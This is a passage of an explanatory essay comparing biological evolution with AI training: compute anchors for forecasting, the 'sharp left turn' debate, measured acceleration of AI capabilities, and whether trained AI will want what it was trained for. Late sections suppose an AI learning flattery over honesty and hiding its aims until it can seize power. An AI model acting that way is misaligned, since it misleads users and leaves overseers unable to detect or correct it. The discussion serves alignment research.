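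Byrnes answered that people still do most of the work in such searches. A 2021 search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. By his count, the search supplied at most 104 bits of information, which somebody would have to add to probably thousands of lines of human-written code.

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, is a harder case for Byrnes. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it could often do the next one, although nobody had programmed it to learn this way. He doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI, because the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it.

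He has been right so far about the algorithms that people write. Leading language models still depend on two human inventions, gradient descent and the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3). But their ability to learn from a prompt came from training, so training has produced at least part of a learner.

### One bit for every 17,000 synapses

The genome is too small to store a human brain in the way that a file of parameters stores a trained model. It holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, according to Cotra, while the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Suppose the genome listed which neuron each synapse connects to. Picking one neuron out of 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so even the lower number of synapses would need

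10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome holds. Even if all human DNA described only the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. A nematode doesn't face it, because listing its 302 neurons and 7,500 synapses would take about eight kilobytes and its genome holds roughly 25 megabytes. Its genes could in principle specify every connection, whereas human genes have to specify rules for growing and adjusting connections.

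Such rules can still build in a great deal of ability. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the example of a newborn zebra in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, far too soon to have learned how by trial and error.

Patel concluded that evolution found an algorithm for learning and that the knowledge comes later. He put the genome at three gigabytes, which seems to be a slip. Human DNA has three billion letters, but each carries only two bits, so the total is about 750 megabytes. The correction strengthens his point. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, nearly 200 times as much as the genome, so training can store facts on a scale that evolution couldn't.

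### Born ready to learn

Selection can favour animals that learn quickly, even if they know no more at birth. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. Grimmer models it by assuming that every failure in childhood carries some risk of death. Suppose two animals end up equally skilled, but each month before they master a skill carries a 5% risk of death. The one that takes three months to learn has a 0.95³, or 86%, chance of surviving that period, while the one that takes ten months has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance. Selection therefore acts on the whole course of learning as well as on the final result.

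Small experiments with neural networks reproduce this. The program scores each network after a short period of gradient descent, but the network's offspring inherit the parameters it had before that period, so they inherit nothing it learned. On a task of matching animals and plants to their attributes, networks evolved this way for 4,000 generations were still no better before training, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to master the task, compared with about 1,600 for networks that hadn't evolved.

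The search that achieved this gave 100 networks 100 passes each in every generation, for a total of 40 million passes. It would save computation overall only after about 28,000 networks had used the better starting point. Evolution had plenty of learners that could benefit, because an animal's learning dies with it, apart from what others pick up, and each new animal has to start again. A company can train one model and copy the result as often as it likes, so a good starting point justifies less computation in AI development than in evolution.

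### What the choice does to a forecast

Cotra based anchors on both evolution and one lifetime of learning. Her lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP, the amount a brain performs in 32 years at her assumed 10^15 FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much, and Grok 4 has not changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. The brain's exact speed hardly matters to this comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, gives Carlsmith's likely range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Even at the top of that range, a brain would perform only 10^26 FLOP in 32 years, which is less than Grok 4's training took.

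Cotra did not expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough. Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, and AI systems needed far more experience than people do. Reading GPT-3's training data would take a person about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar's training amounted to 10,000 lifetimes. She therefore centred her estimate a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Her estimate rose to about 10^28 after she gave less weight to amounts that companies could already have afforded.

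Her genome anchor combines evolution with learning. It assumes a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5 × 10^8. The model trains on tasks that last for years, because natural selection tested genomes over whole lives. Training takes 3 × 10^33 FLOP in total, or roughly two billion trials of five years each.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. It would need to perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. Its designers would need to understand how genes produce a brain, or invent something equally compact. She found it more plausible that the size of the genome indicates how much long-term practice an ordinary network needs.

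| Anchor | FLOP | Cotra's weight | Compared with training Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before her adjustments | 10^24 | None separately | One five-hundredth | Already passed |
| Lifetime, after them | 10^28 | 5% | 20 times | 2 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 6 million times | 10 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 × 10^14 times | 20 |

Most of the remaining weight, 65%, went to estimates based on brain-sized neural networks. Someone sure that training resembles a lifetime would expect enough computation to be available about 18 years earlier than someone sure that it resembles evolution. Smaller disagreements also shift the date. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought slow progress in getting networks to learn how to learn was a reason to expect 10^33 operations to be needed instead of 10^28, which would add about seven years.

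### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky thinks none of these quantities is informative. In a 2021 essay quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. Computers and brains use energy in very different ways, and he expects them to use computation in equally different ways. He argues that people don't know how a brain spends its computation or how the first AGI will, and "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock." He also cites Moravec's 1988 prediction that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the speed Moravec had in mind, but human-level AI didn't follow.

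Karnofsky replied that he would take watts seriously as a guide to AI progress if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and begun to master vision and speech as it approached the power a brain uses. He thinks computation comes much closer to having this track record.

Karnofsky also concedes that engineers will almost certainly not build AI by the blind trial and error that the calculation assumes. He replies that this matters less for an upper bound than for a prediction, because engineers who find a method that needs less computation will use it. That holds for the evolution anchor if rerunning evolution would succeed, but not for the lifetime anchor. The lifetime anchor isn't an upper bound, because a child's brain gets its starting design from evolution and nobody knows how to write an equivalent.

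Yudkowsky's deeper complaint is that better methods do more than multiply the value of existing computation. Chess programs partly support him. Extra computation could not in practice have brought the software of 1995 up to the standard of 2015, so a new algorithm can make computation useful at a scale where the old one had stopped improving. At the 1995 standard, however, the gain looks more like a modest multiplier. According to Paul Christiano, modern software could have won that year's computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation.

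When Yudkowsky does make a biological comparison, he places training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. He expects new methods to make training more like a childhood, which would reduce the computation needed and bring AGI sooner.

Cotra's forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040, and in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander considers the 2050s no longer plausible. He doesn't blame the anchors, because keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network that trains on tasks lasting hours to days would have left the result almost unchanged.

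The large error was in the rate of progress. Cotra had based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it because she expected slower progress on a harder goal. Alexander gives the assumed improvement as 30% a year and the actual one as 200%. With hardware included, growth was 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

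Alexander says Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky anticipated has not appeared. Deep learning improved faster than Cotra assumed. Because AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, this is a good test of her growth rates but not of which anchor is correct.

### Ghosts, animals and something in between

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text, before developers use reinforcement learning to improve it further. He told Patel that pretraining is the practical way to reach a starting point with built-in knowledge and ability, because nobody knows how to rerun evolution. But he thinks the products differ, and he calls models ghosts rather than animals because they imitate documents that people wrote.

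Patel objected that pretraining supplies knowledge, whereas evolution supplied the ability to acquire it. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining does two separate things, storing facts and forming the circuits that let a model learn from its prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the rest as a "cognitive core". What remained would be closer to what passes through the genomic bottleneck, though nobody has shown how cleanly the knowledge can be separated from the circuits.

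Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants developers to build something more like an animal. Karpathy describes Sutton's ideal as a single algorithm that learns everything from its own experience. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton's objection to current methods is that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Patel wasn't sure that Sutton would put it that way.

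Karpathy answers that animals don't learn everything from experience either, because evolution prepared them. He thinks animals use reinforcement learning mostly for motor skills. The blogger Zvi doubts this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He finds that he predicts people, himself included, better if he assumes they also use reinforcement learning for intellectual tasks.

Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat human expertise written into a program. Grimmer applies this to standard training, in which people still write the learning algorithm, and argues that engineers should evolve the algorithm too. This would make Byrnes's division of labour temporary, but it wouldn't reduce the computation needed to test each learning algorithm.

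Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that pretraining and reinforcement learning both lie between human evolution and learning on the spot. He places what a model learns from its prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. His description is probably the most accurate of the three, but it gives forecasters little help because the range between a lifetime and evolution runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

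### How much does a learner keep from each word?

Amodei's main evidence is how much data models need. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on human amounts of text, allows 100 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about 11 trillion words, or about 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. If training is like one lifetime of learning, models learn far more slowly than people do.

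The difference between how much language a model and a person learn from seems less puzzling if we compare training with evolution. Grimmer imagines language passing from parent to child for 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day, which comes to 730 billion words. He calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models succeeded just as they reached this scale, with GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens.

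The coincidence probably means little, because evolution could keep almost nothing from each word. A hundred thousand years is about 4,000 generations, with 180 million words in each. Even at the best-case rate of 500 bits per generation, selection would retain one bit for every 365,000 words. Patel calculated in the Karpathy interview that Llama 3's parameters can store 0.07 bits per training token, or about one bit for every ten words. Training may therefore retain tens of thousands of times as much from each word as evolution could, though it still needs far more words than a child does.

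Models can also learn during use. Patel calculates that Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes in its working memory for each token in a prompt, 35 million times as much as its parameters gain from a token of training. He wonders whether this is why models seem most intelligent when they correct themselves during a conversation. But the ratio compares only storage. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so it carries at most 17 bits. The rest of the 320 kilobytes comes from processing the token with what the model already knows.

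Models do learn new things from prompts. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen before, and the model roughly worked out the relationship between them. Karpathy mentions research in which a network that learned this way appeared to run something like gradient descent internally. If so, gradient descent produced another learning process, which is the strongest similarity between training and the evolution of the brain.

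But what a deployed model learns during a conversation usually doesn't last. In Byrnes's example, a system reads the claim that minimum wages often don't cause unemployment, which seems to conflict with what it knows about supply and demand. If the system is still in training, its parameters can change to reconcile the two, and it can build on the result from then on. A deployed model with fixed parameters can also reconcile them, but it loses the insight when the conversation ends unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it.

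Amodei thinks much longer prompts may be enough, and says the only obstacle is the expense of running the model. Patel asked why companies then build so many practice environments for particular programs such as Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is to make models general, as training on a wider range of text did for GPT-2, rather than to teach every skill separately. A prompt of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or a little over five weeks of a person's experience of language at 20,000 words a day.

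## Does the rapid rise of humans predict sudden leaps in AI capability?

The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago, 99% of the way from the first neurons to today. If a 90-day training run followed the same timetable, the AI would still be at the level of an ancestral ape a day before the end, and everything since the invention of farming would happen in about the last two minutes. Some people therefore think an AI could also leap ahead during training, perhaps faster than its developers could react.

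### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team to train an AI that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it probably won't need specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for better rocket engineers.

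Soares uses "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities leap. He also predicts that the AI's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intended, will fail to generalise along with its abilities. One can accept the prediction of a leap without accepting the one about alignment.

He expects a leap because he thinks many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares general intelligence to a well that a system slides into once something pushes it far enough. Natural selection pushed apes into the well without any foresight, so he expects training to do the same to AI. The AI wouldn't have to redesign itself, since humans far outperform other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

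As evidence, Soares points to airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, where humans with machines suddenly overtook every other species. He describes the curves for these measures as "sharply kinked".

### Brains, aeroplanes and what leapt

These measurements are about what humans can do to the world, which is only one of three levels at which people compare evolution with AI:

| Level | In human history | In AI |
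|---|---|---|
| The process that shapes the learner | Natural selection acting on apes | Engineers choosing designs, data and training methods |
| The learner | A brain with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's | A model in training |
| The effect on the world | Stone tools, then farms, then aircraft | Scientific discoveries, economic growth |

A leap at one level doesn't imply a leap at the others. An aircraft depends on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and a person who grew up alone in a forest could not build one, despite having much the same brain as an engineer. So the kink in airspeed could have appeared even if brains improved smoothly.

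Natural selection never favoured building aircraft, and for most of evolutionary history it hardly favoured general problem-solving. Technological ability could therefore rise suddenly once selection began to favour the skills behind it. AI developers reward useful work at every stage, so useful abilities should appear earlier in AI and improve more gradually.

### A billion lessons, lost at death

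AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that whatever an animal learns disappears when it dies, so its offspring have to start again. He attributes the human leap to culture, which reduces this loss by passing some of each generation's knowledge to the next.

Pope estimates how much this mattered. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, then culture makes

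1.2 × 10^9 × 10^−4 = 120,000

updates per generation, so it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, brains did not suddenly get much better. They had been improving smoothly, and culture allowed their learning to accumulate.

The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which is doubtful. In the best-case example of a sexual species whose genome had a million sites, selection gained an average of 500 bits per generation. If a brain update is worth one bit, culture's advantage over that species falls from 120,000-fold to 240-fold. The best case grows with the square root of the genome's size, so selection would gain 5,000 bits per generation with 100 million sites, reducing the advantage to 24-fold. Even that would be a large speed-up, and real selection gains less than the best case, so the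 explanation doesn't depend on the figure of 100,000.

Training an AI has no comparable waste, according to Pope. Gradient descent changes the model directly, and what the model learns stays in its parameters for the rest of the run. Developers also put most of their computation into one large model, instead of dividing it among millions of small ones and deleting each after brief training.

Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which wastes the computation that went into its predecessors. But Pope points out that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If every model uses r times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used

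1/r + 1/r² + 1/r³ + … = 1/(r − 1)

times as much as the newest one. For a fivefold increase this is a quarter. Even if developers could reuse all the earlier computation perfectly, they would gain only 25%, which is nothing like the gain that culture brought.

### How to repeat the human leap on purpose

Pope lists what a developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one:

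- create a learner inside the training process whose own objective makes no mention of human values
- give that learner billions of times as much optimisation as the process that shapes it
- let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from that process

He thinks this would be a terrible plan even for someone who cared only about capability. One two-level training method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation for the inner learning as for the outer. Performance stayed about the same when later researchers removed almost all of the inner learning.

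The blogger Zvi, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, finds Pope's conditions needlessly strict. A learner inside an AI could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately. It wouldn't need billions of times as much optimisation, as long as it were better at the things that matter. And developers might supervise it but fail to control it. These objections show that an AI could leap ahead in other ways, but not that Pope is wrong about what repeating the human leap would take, which is all his list covers.

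Pope himself describes two other ways AI could advance very quickly. AI systems could do AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next, or they could seek out new training data that teach them useful skills. He expects a smaller leap than the human one in either case, because AI development has no huge stock of wasted learning to put to use.

Zvi thinks these mechanisms look very much like culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach, and those that produce training data to people writing books for their children. He asks why research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude once many copies of an AI can do a human researcher's work at computer speed. Even if this took a few years, he would call it a sharp enough turn, since the information age has lasted decades, industrial civilisation centuries and farming millennia.

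Zvi is right that Pope's argument can't exclude very fast progress. But the case for such progress here depends on what AI researchers could do, and it would be just as strong if human abilities had risen gradually. It therefore gives little support to using evolution as evidence.

### Beaver dams and a magic spell

There is also some doubt that the end of wasted learning explains the human rise. Other animals don't lose everything at death. Beavers leave dams behind, many young animals learn by watching their parents, and some mothers pass useful microbes to their offspring. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, which could help monkeys imitate each other. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that monkeys gained so little from it.

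Perhaps they had nothing valuable enough to pass on. Culture can act as a search of its own, in which ideas spread, compete, combine and outlive the people who had them. It produced language, trade and control of fire, which let people use less energy on digestion. These discoveries may have mattered more than any increase in how much a child could learn from its parents.

If a 128-bit magic spell made anyone who recited it 50% more likely to leave offspring, apes might spend millions of years with enough memory to learn it but gain nothing until one of them happened to say it. Their reproductive success would then rise suddenly, although their capacity to learn had not changed. If human culture began with a discovery like this, nobody could have predicted the leap by tracking the steady improvement in brains, and an AI might make an equally unexpected one.

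Beaver dams are only a modest problem for Pope, however. A dam doesn't teach a young beaver how to build a better one, and an animal that copies an action without knowing why it works will seldom improve it. Most of Pope's argument would survive if he said that other animals' learning failed to accumulate, rather than that it vanished. The spell is a more serious problem, because his account doesn't explain why human learning began to accumulate when it did. Studying living people may not settle this, because humans have evolved alongside culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, and their talent for learning from each other could be a result of culture as much as its cause.

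### How much evidence is one leap?

Pope concludes that there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the speed of AI development. Zvi replies by imagining a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic success. He argues that such a history would make a sharp left turn seem less likely, so the actual history must be some evidence for one.

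How strongly the human leap suggests that AI will leap too depends on how likely the human leap would have been if learning systems had no general tendency to leap. Suppose the chance of a human leap is 90% if such a tendency exists. If Pope is right that culture caused the human leap, the chance is also about 90% without the tendency, so the leap provides no evidence that the tendency exists.

But suppose someone gives Pope's explanation only a 50% chance of being correct, and thinks that a leap would otherwise have had a 10% chance. Without a general tendency, the chance of a human leap is then

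0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

so the leap is 1.8 times as likely with the tendency as without it. A person who began with a 20% belief in the tendency should raise it to 31%. These inputs are invented, but they show why "no evidence" is too strong for anyone who isn't certain what caused the human rise. They also show that a single leap with a plausible special cause can't justify much confidence.

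### Long chains of reasoning

Since Pope wrote, developers have started to train models by reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which brings back part of the two-level structure he thought they would avoid. A model may write tens of thousands of words while it works on a problem, trying approaches and correcting itself. The training program scores the answer and adjusts the parameters only after the model has finished. The reasoning is a little like a lifetime of learning, and the adjustment like a generation of selection.

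A model's chain of reasoning is only partly like an animal's lifetime. Gradient descent can make particular steps in the reasoning more or less likely, whereas natural selection can't write what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each problem with everything it learned from earlier ones, including what it knows about human values from text. So less is lost from one chain of reasoning to the next than from one generation of mice to the next.

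Deployed models usually keep nothing from a conversation, which weakens Pope's contrast between animals and AI. Training on saved conversations would help only if developers could tell the good ideas from the bad.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes, who prefers to compare AI training with a lifetime of learning, divides scientific progress into producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on them. He thinks Pope discusses how ideas get passed on, but not how they get selected or built on. A group of mathematicians can spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data, because they notice which ideas make sense and discard the rest.

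When Byrnes wrote his review, he thought publicly available models could not do all of this to any significant degree. He expected a future advance to give AI the ability in every field, from economics to philosophy. But he would bet on a gradual transition over perhaps a couple of years, rather than one within a single training run.

Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, thinks a system can teach itself wherever it can judge its own work better than it can produce it. This suggests that leaps should come first in fields where work is easy to check, and mathematics may be an example. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that other AI proofs followed quickly. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.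 These proofs are a sudden change in what AI does for mathematics, but they don't show a simultaneous leap in fields without such a checker.

### Has progress been steady?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change came around the time developers introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't use long reasoning.

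METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of these lengths before looking for a change, because they have grown roughly exponentially. Steady progress on that scale means the length doubles at regular intervals. The same progress plotted in hours is a curve that keeps getting steeper, so whether progress looks sudden depends partly on the scale.

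A change of method therefore roughly doubled the pace, and steady progress followed. This fits Pope's account better than it fits a sharp left turn, but the index is too imprecise to show a small leap. The 90% confidence interval for o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, runs from 133 to 138 points. At 14 points a year, that 5-point range equals more than four months of progress.

METR has since found a further acceleration inside Anthropic, which gave it unusual access to internal data. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimates capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Zvi adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement,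 in which AI systems build better successors by themselves, less than a year away.

The acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included. Released models alone could suggest that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one step up with Anthropic's Mythos model. Outsiders can't properly check the acceleration because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, including the analysis of bottlenecks.

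OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more uneven picture of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement is large, but two dates are too few to show whether it came gradually or in jumps. The agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. If a single general ability had suddenly appeared, the differences between tasks like these would probably be smaller.

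Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than at tests. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far less than extrapolations of METR's results predict. Naam argues that this is because tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messier. This is a good reason not to use benchmarks to estimate how long a task AI can complete in real work. It doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks while still failing at long ones.

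A twofold acceleration is also far smaller than the factor of 100,000 that Pope calculated for human culture, which would take almost 17 doublings. The acceleration METR describes looks more like the early part of Pope's first route to rapid progress, in which AI contributes to AI research, than like a mind suddenly becoming general during training.

### Tests that could settle it

Faster progress from one model to the next wouldn't favor Soares or Pope, since both allow for it. If a model suddenly improved in many unrelated fields during one training run, with no matching change in its data, training method or rate of computation, that would strongly support Soares. Pope's account would be better supported if abilities kept rising smoothly with computation and any jumps in a field followed new data or answers in that field becoming easier to check.

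Developers could look for sudden leaps by saving a copy of the model every few hours and giving each copy the same wide range of unfamiliar problems. Comparing models finished months apart would miss a leap that took one day. The tests would also need to give partial credit, because steady improvement can otherwise look like a leap. If a problem has ten steps and a model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 11% to 60%.

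According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published another possible measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity can change smoothly even if a model gains a new ability, because most text doesn't require that ability. A smooth perplexity curve would therefore be weak evidence against a leap unless scores on the tests of unfamiliar problems also rose smoothly.

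Soares says he could change his mind if AI passed some threshold of capability without a sharp left turn, but he hopes to recognise the threshold when he sees it rather than name it in advance. That makes it hard to count steady progress so far as evidence against his view. For a fair test, he would need to specify the threshold before a model reaches it.

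## Does the gap between reproductive success and human desires predict what trained AI will want?

A sharp left turn would be dangerous mainly if the AI's aims differed from its developers' intentions. People who expect such a difference often point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, yet their descendants use contraception. Biologists call an organism's success in passing on its genes, including copies carried by relatives, its inclusive genetic fitness. Selection for fitness produced people who mostly want other things, so training an AI for one goal may produce an AI that pursues another. In this debate, an AI "wants" the outcomes that its behaviour steers towards.

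The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

### From hidden nuts to sucralose

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, illustrates the gap with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so the habit spread. To hide nuts as part of a plan to have offspring, a squirrel would need a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating. An instinct to hide nuts required a much less capable brain. The instinct works rather badly, since the few existing studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly by forgetting where they put them.

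Human tastes have a similar history. People's ancestors had to eat long before anyone understood nutrition, and selection favoured a liking for sweetness, which usually came with calories. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for fitness. Sucralose now provides sweetness without calories, and contraception allows sex without children. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could make fast food. He expects a similar change in AI systems that are helpful today.

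Training an AI can reward a proxy in the same way. Suppose a chatbot is trained on users' ratings of its answers. A chatbot that aims to help and one that aims for approval will usually give the same answers and get the same ratings. Their answers differ when a user would rather hear something false, or when the approval-seeking chatbot finds a new way to win approval.

Evolution clearly supports the weak claim that selecting for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained."

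### Are eight billion people a failure?

Some critics deny that humans are a good example of failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts copies of human genes and concludes that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *A lot of people want kids*, that people hardly behave as if they were trying to spread their genes. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. In a country where women have 1.5 children on average, rather than the 2.1 that would keep the population steady, each generation is about 30% smaller than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that prevents disease by replacing all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery. They expect most parents would eventually choose it, because parents care about their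 children and not about DNA.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that this thought experiment confuses two meanings of "gene", a stretch of DNA and a unit of heredity that any molecule could carry. Selection favours heritable traits. If it favoured the molecule itself, animals would gain by packing spare copies of their genome into every cell. So if the treated children could still pass on their parents' traits, the treatment would not reduce fitness in the relevant sense. This objection addresses the DNA example but does not explain the sperm bank example.

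In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares grants that probably no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have made it. This was truer of ancestral humans than of people today. Enthusiasm for donating to sperm banks could now greatly raise a man's fitness, but selection could not favour it before sperm banks existed.

A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* remarked that humans reproduce far more than they would by chance, but far less than they could. People's desires served reproductive fitness fairly well until people had many more options. This timing is worrying for AI because a chatbot's good behaviour today may likewise depend on how little it can do.

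### What evolution could not do

Evolution had no goal, but the argument can refer to what selection favoured instead. Evolution's lack of foresight matters more, because selection could not act against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed.

Selection could not have produced a desire for fitness itself either. Pope argues that no ancestral human had the concept, so people could not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection can only act on differences. Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that no brain represented the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. A language model, by contrast, has read a great deal about honesty before its developers start rewarding honesty, so training has a concept to work with. But having the concept doesn't imply caring about honesty. A model can imitate a friend without being friendly, and Yudkowsky and Soares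 observe in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

Evolution also shaped minds indirectly, by shaping the genes they develop from. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare this to training a program that then trains a neural network, in which odd habits would be unsurprising. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, as learning adjusts a brain, so they expect a much closer link between training and behaviour. Their example is a child raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, who will almost certainly condemn it too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for." The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their example also relies on evolution more than they acknowledge, because children are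 born with a strong tendency to pick up the norms of the people around them, which an artificial network may lack.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference and think it makes matters worse. They argue that a genome has room for only a few social instincts, so making an ape genuinely friendly was a compact way to make it look friendly. Gradient descent can store far more patterns in a network, so the network could learn separately when honesty is useful and when it can lie safely. This is speculation, but it exposes a gap in the critics' case, because finer control over a network makes it easier to instil a good imitation of a value as well as the value itself.

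Evolution could not correct a brain during its owner's life. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* notes that evolution supplied the reward circuitry and never intervened again. AI developers choose the data and rewards, test the model, and train it further. Barnett and colleagues say OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company used this cycle to find and fix problems. Paul Christiano prefers to compare training with animal breeding. He thinks that if the most capable friendly people in each generation had bred humans for friendliness, the method might have kept working even as humans became far more capable than they are now.

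However, developers can only correct what they can recognise. Suppose raters would score a truthful answer and a flattering one equally in 990 of 1,000 conversations, and would prefer the flattering one in six of the other ten. Which habit the chatbot learns then depends on those ten conversations, and they favour flattery. A million conversations of the same kind would only make that preference clearer.

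It is even harder to test what an AI would do if it could seize power. Nobody can safely give it a real opportunity, and a capable AI might recognise a fake one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think developers must succeed on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, such as that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. This gives developers time to learn from mistakes if weaker systems make the same ones as stronger systems. If an AI hid its aims until it could seize power, developers would have no earlier mistakes to learn from.

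### A love of dogs and a button

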